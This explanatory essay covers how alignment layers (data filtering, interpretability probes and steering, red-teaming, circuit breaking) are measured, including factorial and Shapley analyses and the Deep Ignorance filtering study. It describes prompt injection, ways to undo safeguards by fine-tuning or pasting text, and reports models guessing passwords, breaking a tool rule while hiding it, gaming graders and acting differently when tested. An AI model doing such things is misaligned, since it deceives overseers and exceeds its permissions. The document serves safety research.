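# How much data curation, interpretability and red-teaming each contribute to aligning large models

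## The layers of an alignment pipeline

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Alignment means getting such a model to behave as its developers intend, which includes refusing to assist with serious harm and not pursuing aims that nobody gave it. Developers combine several methods. They choose which texts the model learns from (data curation) and then train it on examples of good behavior. They also examine the inside of the network for signs of problems (interpretability) and have people or other models attack it to find failures (red-teaming). Each of these is a layer, a safeguard or stage that should make harmful behavior less likely or reveal it. How much a layer can contribute depends on when developers apply it in the process of making a model.

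### From raw text to release

Claude Opus 5 is a convenient model to follow through the pipeline because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with it in July 2026, covers most of the stages.

Pretraining comes first. The network starts with random weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training software feeds it text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For Opus 5, Anthropic used public web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It cleaned this data with methods that included removing duplicates and classifying documents. Data curation therefore begins before there is a model to inspect or attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains in its report on mitigations that developers can also filter out dangerous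 material, using keyword lists or classifiers that look for content such as weapons development. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. It may well respond to a question with more questions in the same style.

Many developers then add midtraining, in which the model keeps predicting the next word but on a smaller, selected body of text. This text might favor mathematics and code, and it can also include documents, often machine-written, about how an AI system should behave. The learning method is the same as in pretraining, so midtraining's effects come mostly from the choice of text.

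Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example conversations, including refusals of harmful requests, and the model learns to imitate them. In preference training, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. People cannot judge every answer a model produces, so developers first train a separate reward model to predict the human choices (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). Reinforcement learning then makes answers with high predicted reward more likely. Some developers replace part of the human judgment with an AI system that grades answers against written principles. Others reward results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. All of these signals have flaws that a model can learn to exploit, which researchers call reward hacking. Curation continues during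 post-training, since someone selects the demonstrations and the training tasks.

Auditing overlaps with post-training. For example, Anthropic tested snapshots of Opus 5 throughout that stage. An automated review covered summaries of roughly 1.5 million reinforcement-learning episodes. Claude models read about 400 full transcripts, and a human checked the noteworthy claims. In a separate automated red-teaming audit, investigator models ran about 3,200 sessions against Opus 5, based on about 1,600 scenario descriptions. The investigators could invent users, fake tool results, and rewind a conversation to try another approach. Another model scored Opus 5's behavior on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic also examined Opus 5's internals and detected cases in which the model was aware of being graded but did not mention it.

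The last stage adds safeguards around the finished model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025) distinguishes model-level mitigations, such as safety training, from product-level ones, such as a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and limits on network access. Two Anthropic models from November 2026 show this separation most clearly. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards. When those safeguards block a request, Opus 4.8 answers it if it concerns cybersecurity and Opus 5 if it concerns biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Both are older models. Anthropic can tighten or loosen these safeguards without retraining anything.

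### Activations, probes, features and steering

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to summarize a web page, and someone has planted a sentence on the page telling the agent to ignore the user and send out a password file. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. What could someone learn by observing the network's internals?

The network processes the page in a series of steps. At each step, it computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for each fragment of text. We write *h* for one such list. The overall pattern in *h* may differ between pages that contain a planted command and pages that do not, even if no single number in *h* indicates a planted command.

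A probe exploits that difference. Researchers run the model on many pages of both kinds, record *h* each time, and fit a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

comes out high for the poisoned pages and low for the clean ones. (The dot means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the products.) A score above a chosen threshold raises a flag. The Forum points out that probes cost much less to run than a second language model, and that they can pick up a problem inside the network even when the visible text looks harmless. They also generally need retraining for each new model version, and they may miss attacks unlike those in the training examples.

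A probe finds only what its builders had labeled examples of. Sparse autoencoders are for the case where nobody knows in advance what to look for. Such a tool learns a large dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂, and so on, and rebuilds each list of activations as a weighted sum,

*h* ≈ *c* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …,

where *c* is a constant and training pushes nearly all the weights *a* to zero for any given text. Each direction is a feature. People then read the texts on which a feature is active and guess what it tracks. One feature might be active on commands addressed to an AI, another on passwords. The guess may be wrong, and the sum only approximates *h*, so some information drops out.

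Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. To steer along a feature *d*, researchers replace the activation *h* with *h* + α*d*, where α sets the strength. With a negative α on the "commands addressed to an AI" feature, the agent might stop obeying the planted sentence, which would be evidence that the direction affects behavior. A probe alone cannot provide this evidence, because the pattern it detects can accompany a behavior without causing it. If α is too large in magnitude, the output usually turns to nonsense.

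Developers already use interpretability tools on commercial models. In February 2026, Anthropic experimented with sparse autoencoder features, among other methods, in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In June, it reported that tests and real use seemed largely distinguishable in Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations, though this had so far had only modest effects on the model's behavior.

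One case from Opus 5 illustrates what interpretability can add. The model used a command-line tool to fetch a web page, although its instructions prohibited that method, and did not tell the user. In its written reasoning, it had argued that the rule did not apply. Ordinary transcript monitoring caught the violation. Anthropic then ran a tool that translates activations into words, and the output suggested that the model was considering how a grader would see the act and had some internal awareness that it was "deceptive". Interpretability therefore added a possible explanation for the violation, though that explanation could be mistaken because it is itself a model's output.

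### Changing, detecting, blocking

Siddiqui and colleagues sort safeguards by whether they act on the data, on the weights and representations during training, or on the deployed system. Sorting them by function is more useful for judging how much each contributes. A layer can change the model, detect a problem in it, or block an output at run time.

Data curation, midtraining and post-training all change the model, though not equally deeply. Filtering aims to keep the model from acquiring a capability at all. Siddiqui and colleagues write that it has to catch nearly every document that gives rise to the capability, and that even then the model may work out the missing knowledge from harmless material. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a user can also paste the knowledge into the conversation. Refusal training and preference training mostly suppress capabilities, which stay in the weights.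 The Forum cites research in which a few dozen harmful examples were sometimes enough to undo the training.

Red-teaming and interpretability mostly detect problems, and detection alone does not change a model's weights. For example, the review of training transcripts found Opus 5 stating confident answers that its own reasoning did not support, but this finding did not itself make the model's answers more honest. To reduce risk, someone has to retrain the model, put a block in front of it, restrict who can use it or hold back the release. The Forum describes adversarial training, in which developers search for failures by red-teaming and then build fixes into the training, though this may still fail against novel attacks. Any resulting improvement comes from the search and the retraining together. Steering is an exception among interpretability methods because it acts on behavior directly.

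A clean audit can also mislead if the model behaves well because it suspects it is being evaluated. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

Blocking is the easiest job to measure because a tester can switch the block off and compare results. Anthropic did this with probes that inspect what an agent's tools return before the model acts on it. Shade, an automated red-teaming tool built by the company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at planting instructions in each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended reasoning on, the probes reduced the attack success rate from 7.03% to 2.09% for the older Opus 4.8 and from 0.56% to 0.18% for Opus 5. Both reductions are roughly 70%, but the absolute drop was about five percentage points for Opus 4.8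 and less than half a point for Opus 5, because better training had left the probes little to catch. Any measure of what one layer adds therefore depends on the other layers.

The rate per attempt also understates the risk, because a persistent attacker needs only one success. With the probes on, Shade succeeded at least once in 15 of the 40 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in 4 of 40 against Opus 5. The developer ran these tests on its own products. Shade had tuned its attacks on earlier models, so an attacker working directly against Opus 5 might do better.

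### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse occurs when a person gets harmful help from a model, while misalignment occurs when the model itself does something its developers and users did not intend. Anthropic assesses the two under separate threat models. One of its misuse thresholds is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy a known chemical or biological weapon. Its main misalignment scenario involves a system that people rely on heavily, with wide access to sensitive assets and the ability to act on its own and hide what it does.

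A model can act in misaligned ways without having a secret plan. An early snapshot of Opus 5, accidentally logged out of a service during an evaluation, tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, which nobody had authorized. Anthropic judged that in incidents of this kind the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing an independent goal.

Evidence about one problem reveals little about the other, though people often cite it as if it applied to both. Removing virology papers from the training data may make a model less useful to a would-be poisoner, but it gives no reason to expect the model to guess fewer passwords. A model that withstands thousands of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals) is hard for strangers to talk into misbehaving, but it may still cheat on a coding task when nobody is attacking it. The Shade results above on prompt injection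 are evidence about misuse because a human attacker supplies the bad intent, even though the agent turns against its own user. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) also list jailbreaks and prompt injection separately from alignment tests, such as those for obeying restrictions and not deceiving users.

A developer can revise its assessment of misalignment risk without changing its biological safeguards. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5 but raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

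A safeguard against misuse can make measured alignment slightly worse. When a classifier blocks a request to Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The combined system scored lower than Opus 5 alone on some alignment dimensions because Opus 4.8 is less aligned. Anthropic believes the combination is still safer, since Opus 4.8 is also less capable.

### Why developers combine layers

Since every layer has known gaps, developers combine them, hoping that one will catch what another misses, an approach security engineers call defense in depth. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as typical practice among developers and says data filtering should not be used alone. The mix of layers varies. A model with stronger behavioral training may need fewer access restrictions, and a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot rely on outside classifiers, because anyone who downloads the weights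 can run the model without them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) applies the idea to the whole life of a model: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against both misuse and misalignment after public release.

Stacking layers adds more safety when they fail on different cases. If two layers each stop 90% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when their failures are independent, and 10% do when they fail on the same attacks. The Forum describes testing safeguards individually to find weak components, and together because parts that work in isolation can fail in combination.

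Published tests often measure safeguards together but not separately. For agents that use a web browser, Anthropic combines probes on incoming content with a classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing actions, and says that the two fail independently. Professional red-teamers' attacks on Opus 5 (with extended reasoning) succeeded at least once in 11 of 129 scenarios with both safeguards off, and in none with both on. This is strong evidence that the pair works, but finding out which safeguard stopped the attacks, or whether either would have been enough alone, would require an ablation, a test that removes one component at a time.

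## How a layer's contribution is measured

Measuring the separate effects of Anthropic's two browser safeguards would require at least one more test condition, and the results would depend on which condition the testers chose.

In an invented example, a developer sends a model a fixed set of harmful requests and counts how often it complies. The model complies with 40% of them without safeguards, 20% with either layer A or layer B alone, and 10% with both. Layer A therefore lowers the rate by 20 percentage points when it is added first, but by 10 when it is added after B.

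### Adding one layer or removing one

One design adds a single layer to the unprotected model. Adding A lowers the failure rate from 40% to 20%, a contribution of 20 points. Another design, the usual form of ablation, removes a single layer from the complete pipeline. Removing A raises the failure rate from 10% to 20%, so its contribution is 10 points. Both figures are marginal contributions of A, and they differ because B was absent in the first test and present in the second.

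Adding each layer on its own to a model without safeguards shows a developer what a first safeguard will achieve, while removing a layer from a finished pipeline shows how much protection the pipeline would lose without it. Removal can be badly misleading when two layers catch the same attacks. Taking out either one changes nothing, so both look useless, although taking out both would let those attacks through. In that case, adding each layer on its own overstates their combined contribution, because it counts the same catches for both.

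If A and B are both filters that check the same requests, adding B to A lowers the failure rate by *f*(A) × (1 − *q*), where *f*(A) is the failure rate with A alone and *q* is the share of A's misses that B also misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives this formula for jailbreak defenses. Here *f*(A) is 20% and *q* is one half, so B lowers the failure rate by 20 × ½ = 10 points.

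Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, show that measuring contributions one at a time can be a poor guide to choosing a combination. They defended a model with 8 billion parameters by putting examples of different kinds of jailbreak in its prompt. A score from 0 to 1 combined resistance to new attacks with willingness to answer harmless requests, and the undefended model scored 0.20. The two kinds that did best alone scored only 0.54 together, and the two whose removal from the full set hurt most scored 0.64. A pair whose second kind was chosen for what it added to the first scored 0.85. Five random pairs averaged 0.62, higher than the 0.54 from combining the two best individual kinds, though five pairs is a small sample.

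### Testing every combination

A full factorial design tests every combination of layers. Two layers have four combinations, which give the four numbers in the invented case. Only this design can measure the interaction, which is the difference between the layers' combined effect and the effect predicted from each layer separately.

Medical researchers use the same design to test two treatments in one trial. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, give formulas that carry over directly. Write *f*(0) for the failure rate with no layer and *f*(AB) for the rate with both. In percentage points, the interaction is

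*I* = *f*(AB) − *f*(A) − *f*(B) + *f*(0),

and zero means no interaction. In ratios, it is

*R* = [*f*(AB) × *f*(0)] / [*f*(A) × *f*(B)],

and one means no interaction.

For the invented case, *I* = 10 − 20 − 20 + 40 = 10 points. If the two effects added up, the layers would remove 40 points and leave no failures. The failure rate is still 10%, so the layers overlap when measured in points. But each layer halves the failure rate whether or not the other is there, so they do not interact when measured as a ratio, and *R* = (10 × 40) / (20 × 20) = 1.

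Both readings are correct. Walter and Belo point out that having no interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* adds that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one of the two scales. So saying that two layers interact tells the reader very little unless the scale is given. Points are the natural scale for counting harmful answers, while ratios are better for checking whether a layer still catches its usual share of what reaches it.

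Now suppose that the failure rate with both layers is 18% instead of 10%, with everything else unchanged.

| Measure | Both layers: 10% | Both layers: 18% |
|---|---|---|
| A added first | 20 points | 20 points |
| A added second | 10 points | 2 points |
| Interaction in points (*I*) | 10 | 18 |
| Interaction in ratios (*R*) | 1 | 1.8 |
| Shapley value of A | 15 points | 11 points |

Layer A still halves failures on its own, but it now removes only a tenth of those that remain after layer B. The layers overlap on both scales. A developer who tested each layer separately would see the same numbers in both cases.

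Interactions are also hard to measure precisely, and Walter and Belo note that factorial trials often have too few patients to detect them. Suppose the developer in the invented case used 200 separate requests in each of the four conditions. The effect of A, averaged over the conditions with and without B, would be 15 points with a margin of error of about 6. The interaction would be 10 points with a margin of about 11, so the true interaction could be zero. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many requests.

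*Deep Ignorance* (2025) combined data filtering with circuit breaking, a later intervention on the model's internal representations, and *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared versions of pretraining before and after further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) varied only the last stretch of pretraining, using ordinary web text for some models and safety-related text for others, and then gave all of them the same post-training. In its reinforcement-learning tests, the two kinds of model learned the new task equally well but differed in how often they refused harmful requests. An early layer's effect may therefore not be apparent until the model is trained further in ways that could weaken it.

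When layers change the model's weights, their order can also matter. A factorial table has one cell for "A and B", but applying A and then B can produce a different model from applying B and then A. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) found that order had large effects among methods for editing models, compressing them or removing knowledge from them. *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 144 ordered pairs of defenses on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each pair targeted two different risks from among harmful answers, memorized private data and social stereotypes. In 57 of the 144 cases, the later defense reduced the risk it targeted but partly undid the earlier protection.

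The damage a second defense does to the first can be measured by dividing the increase in the first risk by the reduction the first defense had achieved. A value of 1 means the whole gain is gone. On the smallest Llama model, a privacy defense applied after safety training gave 0.31, so it undid almost a third of the safety gain. In the reverse order, the value was −0.06, meaning the safety training slightly improved privacy. A study of such layers should test both orders separately, or at least use the order that developers use in practice.

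### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value deals with the dependence on what else is present by averaging over it. It comes from the theory of cooperative games, where players jointly earn a sum and have to divide it. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random." List every order in which the layers could join, note how much each layer adds when its turn comes, and take the average. For two layers there are only two orders, so

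φ(A) = ½[*f*(0) − *f*(A)] + ½[*f*(B) − *f*(AB)].

In the invented case this is ½ × 20 + ½ × 10 = 15 points. B also gets 15, and together they account for the whole drop from 40% to 10%. The values always add up to the total improvement, which neither of the one-at-a-time designs guarantees. The orders are used only in the calculation, and nobody has to install the layers that way.

The average hides the overlap between layers. The formula can also be written φ(A) = [*f*(0) − *f*(A)] − *I*/2, which subtracts half of the interaction, *I*, from each layer's individual effect. Two other layers might each lower failure from 40% to 25% alone and to 10% together. Their effects would not overlap, yet their Shapley values would also be 15 points each. Someone deciding whether to keep a layer would learn more from the four original failure rates.

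The number of combinations to test also grows quickly. With *n* layers there are 2ⁿ, which is 8 for three layers and 1,024 for ten. No published study seems to have computed Shapley values that divide credit among data curation, interpretability and red-teaming as whole layers. The closest work divides credit within a single layer.

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) valued nine sources of preference data in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*. Training a model on every non-empty combination of sources would have required 511 models, but their shortcut needed only nine, one for each source. With certain preference-training methods, if training reaches its ideal optimum, each source shifts the model's relative preference between two answers by a fixed amount, regardless of any earlier training. The researchers could therefore score any combination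 by adding up the shifts from the single-source models. Because real training stops short of the ideal, they also trained some combinations in full to check the shortcut. Its errors were no more than twice the difference between repeated trainings on the same data. The shortcut does not apply to a pretraining filter or a probe, because neither works by adding up preferences.

Zhou and colleagues applied the Shapley value to red-teaming data. They computed exact values only for simulated cases with 20 invented attacks. For a real model, they tested a sample of combinations and trained a second model to predict the rest. Their results also suggest that judging red-teaming by the number of successful attacks can mislead. Across ten kinds of jailbreak, the ranking by success against an undefended model barely matched the ranking by usefulness for defense (a rank correlation of 0.215, where 1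 is perfect agreement), and one kind that never succeeded was the second most useful.

### Helping investigators and slowing attackers

Researchers usually measure the contribution of alignment auditing tools by uplift, because an audit does not itself lower a model's failure rate. They give investigators a model with a known problem, let some of them use a tool, and compare how often each group finds the problem. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran an AI investigator 16 times on each model with each tool, against a baseline of ordinary chat. They found that tools that looked good in isolation often did not help the investigator.

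Uplift measures how much a tool adds to what a particular investigator can already do with their existing resources. It does not measure how much safer a released model becomes, since that depends on how developers fix the problems found. To measure the whole effect of an audit or a red-teaming exercise, researchers would have to compare a model whose developers acted on the findings with one whose developers never saw them.

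Attacker effort can reveal differences in durability between safeguards that have the same failure rate today. Researchers measure how much work it takes to break each safeguard, such as how much fine-tuning restores a suppressed capability. *DETER* (2026) compares safeguards by how much effort it later takes to acquire the suppressed knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on language models in which undoing data filtering took orders of magnitude more fine-tuning compute than undoing post-training safeguards.

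This measure captures only the effort needed for the easiest attack the researchers tried, and a cleverer attacker may find an easier one. The effort needed for fine-tuning matters mainly when outsiders can train the model, as they can when a developer publishes the weights. The measure also doesn't apply when a model misbehaves without being attacked.

### Threats to validity

Retraining is expensive, and this skews the evidence. Switching off a classifier takes seconds, but removing a pretraining filter means training the model again from the start. Experiments on curation therefore tend to use small models, and researchers often train each version only once. Meng and colleagues trained each version once, and they caution that their 57 conflicts describe the runs they observed and do not estimate how often such conflicts would recur. Tamine and colleagues handled this better by repeating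 the same training with different random seeds and using the resulting variation as a baseline for comparison. Attack results also vary from run to run. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same automated attack on the same undefended model more than once, the success of individual harmful requests had a correlation of only 0.62 between runs.

A benchmark can also be a poor proxy for the outcome that matters. In the same experiments, a probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it blocked none of the attacks once the attacker took it into account. The software around a model can also change the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models on the same cases directly and through several scaffolds, which are programs that manage how a model works through a task. Across four benchmarks, 75.9% of responses were safe with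 direct calls and 68.6% with a scaffold called map-reduce. These pooled figures are rough because the benchmarks define "safe" differently. Still, a layer that improved safety by seven points in one setup might only be offsetting the effect of that setup.

Results tend to look best when the test resembles the training. Much of the evidence on interpretability comes from models that researchers fine-tuned to have a hidden problem, and narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three activation-reading tools on behavior that nobody had planted. An AI predictor read a transcript and judged whether a given change to the prompt would change the behavior. It was no more accurate with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The same kinds of tool had clearly helped in earlier work on planted behavior,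 but the task was also different, so the planting may not explain the whole contrast. The paper also cites a method for training models to explain themselves that gained 35 points in a narrow test with planted hints and 2 points on more general questions.

One layer can look better than another simply because it received more resources. If a company spends a year on data filtering and a week on red-teaming, the difference in results partly reflects the difference in effort. Equal limits are hard to set even in a careful experiment. Sheshadri and colleagues capped the text their investigator could write but did not count the output of its tools, and the most successful tools used another model to generate many extra prompts. Some of their advantage may come from that additional computation.

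Evaluation awareness can make a layer look effective when it isn't. In the earlier invented example of a model that fails 40% of the time, suppose layer A only teaches the model to recognize half of the tests, and the model behaves perfectly on those. The measured failure rate drops from 40% to 20%, though the model's behavior in ordinary use hasn't changed. Training on transcripts of past audits seems especially likely to have this effect. The problem is smaller when testing an outside classifier, since the model gets the same prompt whether the classifier is on or off, but the failure rate measured without the classifier may still be too low.

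### Why a percentage needs a baseline, a threat and a metric

A claim such as "curation provides half of a model's alignment" is incomplete, because a layer's share depends on how it is calculated and on the other layers present. In the invented case, the two layers together remove 30 points of failure. A's share is two thirds if it comes first, one third if it comes second, and half by the Shapley value. If the joint failure rate were 18%, these shares would be 91%, 9% and 50%. Adding a third layer could change all of them even if A stayed the same.

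A layer's measured contribution depends just as much on the threat it is tested against. Alotaibi and Ahmed's strongest safeguard, a classifier that screens prompts and answers, let through 3% of harmful requests under one automated attack and 19% under another that had a thirtieth of the search budget. Neither figure measures whether the model would deceive its own developer.

A layer's measured contribution also depends on the metric. The full set of seven safeguards in that study wrongly refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% predicted from measurements of the separate safeguards. A layer that stops attacks may also increase wrongful refusals, and there is no neutral way to weigh one effect against the other. A checkable claim would report both, for example that adding A to a model that already had B lowered the success rate of a named attack from 20% to 10% and raised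 the rate of wrongful refusals by a stated amount.

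## Filtering dangerous knowledge, with and without circuit breaking

*Deep Ignorance* comes close to that standard for one kind of misuse. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and their colleagues, most of them at EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, trained language models with and without a filter on the training data. They then applied a second safeguard, circuit breaking, to some models of each kind and tested all four combinations against several kinds of attack. Their main concern was models with published weights, which a would-be weapon maker can retrain.

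### The filter

To avoid working with truly dangerous text, the team targeted the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, a public exam of about 1,270 multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and the genetic modification of viruses. Experts wrote the questions to be harmless in themselves but close to what someone would need to know to build a biological weapon. The exam comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects.

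A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 of those papers, and the team narrowed them down to a blocklist of 6,178. The team flagged any training document with at least two of these terms as suspect. More than 90% of documents passed this check, which takes only a text search. The team could then delete the suspect documents or have a small classifier check them first, to keep harmless ones such as a leaflet telling people to cover their coughs so that they don't spread pathogens.

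The strong filter deleted every suspect document, which came to 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in midtraining. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in midtraining, where it deleted only 4.96% of the documents. The weak filter added 0.61% to the computation needed for training, and a version that used the classifier in both stages added 0.83%.

On a set of labeled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of those on the target subjects, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else. A much weaker filter deleted less than 1% of the pretraining documents and about 2% of the midtraining documents, and still achieved roughly 60% of the strong filter's reduction in exam scores. Much of the effect may therefore come from a small set of documents. The researchers do not list the model trained with the weaker filter among those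 they attacked, so its resistance to attack is unknown.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 50 billion of them in midtraining. The filtered models were trained on a little of the remaining text more than once to reach the same total. Everything else was identical, so the filter is the likely cause of any large difference between the models. Small differences are harder to interpret because the released set contains only one model for each filter setting.

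### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking is a form of post-training that changes how a finished network processes harmful text. Let *h* again be the activations at some depth in the original network, and *h*′ those at the same place afterwards. On harmless text, the training keeps the two the same:

*h*′ ≈ *h*.

On harmful text, it pushes the new activations to be perpendicular to the old ones:

*h*′ · *h* = 0.

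The later layers of the network were trained to work with the old activations. If the new activations have nothing in common with the old ones, the network should no longer be able to use its stored information about the subject, and its answers should turn into guesses or nonsense.

The team made these changes at six depths in the network using small sets of added weights. They also tried a variant with latent adversarial training, in which a search procedure alters the model's activations to bring back the unwanted answers while the model learns to resist those alterations.

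Circuit breaking, like refusal training, probably leaves the knowledge from pretraining in the network, whereas a filtered model never acquired most of it. The two methods might therefore do equally well on a test but hold up very differently when someone retrains the model.

### The four conditions compared

The original exam questions often reveal their answers. Random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest option scores 46%. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. In a second version of the exam, the model saw each option separately, and the one it gave the highest probability counted as its answer.

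The table shows the weak filter and the plain form of circuit breaking. The exam scores come from EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* page, which documents the released models. The paper plots the results of the other two tests without listing the numbers, so the table describes them in words.

| Condition | Exam, options shown | Exam, options hidden | After fine-tuning on the exam's source papers | With the answer in the prompt |
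|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 43.0% | 36.3% | Score rises | High score |
| Filtering | 34.0% | 26.8% | Score rises but stays below the unfiltered model's | Nearly as high as the unfiltered model's |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | Score soon returns to the unfiltered model's level | Much lower than with filtering, though not plotted separately |
| Both | 25.5% | 26.8% | Score stays low, perhaps slightly lower than with filtering alone | Low score |

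On the plain exam, the effects of filtering and circuit breaking overlap. With the options shown, circuit breaking lowers the score by 13.5 points without filtering and by 8.5 points after filtering. With the options hidden, it lowers the score by 7.3 points without filtering and does not lower it further after filtering.

Some of this overlap was unavoidable. If the two effects had added up, the score with the options shown would have fallen to 20.5%, which is worse than guessing. A model that lacks the knowledge can't consistently score below chance, so the second layer had little room to show an effect. The margin of error on 868 questions is also about 3 points, so the scores near 25% are hard to tell apart.

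The variant with latent adversarial training brought the two scores down to 27.4% and 24.4% without filtering, and to 30.0% and 23.9% with the weak filter added. A developer who looked only at the plain exam could reasonably conclude that filtering was a waste of effort.

Neither filtering nor circuit breaking greatly reduced the model's general ability. The average over four standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading was 56.1% for the unprotected model, 57.9% with filtering, 54.1% with circuit breaking and 56.5% with both. Nearly all of the apparent gain from filtering came from a single reading test, so it may be due to chance in training. Combining the strong filter with plain circuit breaking lowered the average more clearly, to 52.6%.

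### Retraining the model

The differences became obvious when the team fine-tuned the models on the papers that accompany the exam. This was a demanding test because the exam includes questions drawn from those papers. Training ran for about 10,000 steps, or roughly 300 million tokens, and the team averaged results over four runs.

According to a blog post about *Deep Ignorance*, the circuit-broken model's score returned to the unprotected level after a small amount of this training. The filtered models also learned from the papers but remained noticeably behind the unfiltered model throughout. The team uses "tamper-resistant" to mean that a filtered model stays below the unfiltered one, even though fine-tuning still has an effect. The post states that filtering should not be expected to withstand unlimited training on good data.

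Even fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles with no special connection to biology undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents, so they could remove such a safeguard unintentionally and without noticing.

The filtered models might have scored badly only because the filter had also removed practice with exam questions. To check this, the team trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 100,000 multiple-choice items, after removing any that the blocklist caught. Both improved by about 2 points and the gap of nearly 10 points remained, so missing knowledge better explains the low scores.

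The researchers say that filtering was more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as the best post-training safeguards, but they acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much in absolute terms. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect the real obstacle to be finding suitable training text, since the WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000 to make. That argument is plausible for a lone attacker but weaker for a well-funded group, and the researchers say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the success of the attack.

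### Supplying the answer

The team also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when it was in the prompt.

Models with both filtering and circuit breaking continued to answer badly even when the abstract contained the answer. Since filtering alone had failed here, circuit breaking must have made the difference. The graph in the conference version of *Deep Ignorance* shows circuit breaking only on top of filtering, so it doesn't show whether circuit breaking would do equally well alone. The blog post suggests that it does much better than filtering, but gives no figures.

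No combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together, probably because fine-tuning disables the circuit breaking that would have stopped the model from using the text, and the text then makes up for what the filter removed. Combining filtering with circuit breaking still helps against someone who tries only one of these attacks, but an attacker with the weights can use both.

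The researchers note that someone who can find the relevant papers has much less need of the model, which would make the failure with supplied text less serious. But a novice might still want help understanding a paper or applying it to a practical problem. The experiment does not show whether filtering makes a model worse at that, because its questions mainly tested whether a model could find an answer in a passage.

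If a model stays on the developer's servers, the same weakness could be useful, because the developer could give approved biologists access to a database of sensitive papers and leave everyone else with a model that lacks the knowledge. The developer can also screen requests with classifiers, which would make it harder for a user to paste in the missing material.

Filtering and circuit breaking also complemented each other under milder attacks that don't change the model's weights. Circuit breaking held up better than filtering when the prompt included sample questions with correct answers, but filtering did better on average when a search procedure had optimized the beginning of the prompt. Models with both defenses were more resistant than models with filtering alone to the sample questions and to direct manipulation of their activations.

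### False documents and other limits

If filtering out dangerous knowledge protects a model, training it on false information might protect it further. The team had Claude rewrite the biology papers in two ways. One version contained errors a non-expert would not notice, and the other replaced the content with jumbled school-level cell biology. They added each version to the midtraining data of a filtered model.

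This mostly failed. When tested with the answer options shown, the models learned a little more slowly during fine-tuning, but on the other tests the false documents were more likely to raise the score than lower it. The researchers suspect that biology vocabulary, even in false statements, helped the models guess well on the exam. They also think that errors introduced separately into each document never added up to a coherent false belief. Anthropic had some success with synthetic documents in an earlier small demonstration, so this result is stronger evidence against this way of writing them than against the whole approach.

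The exam used to evaluate the filter tests knowledge of facts related to weapons work, but someone who answers every question correctly may still be unable to build a weapon. Even the unfiltered model was weak, scoring 43% on the cleaned-up exam, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size. A more capable model might be better at working out what the filter removed.

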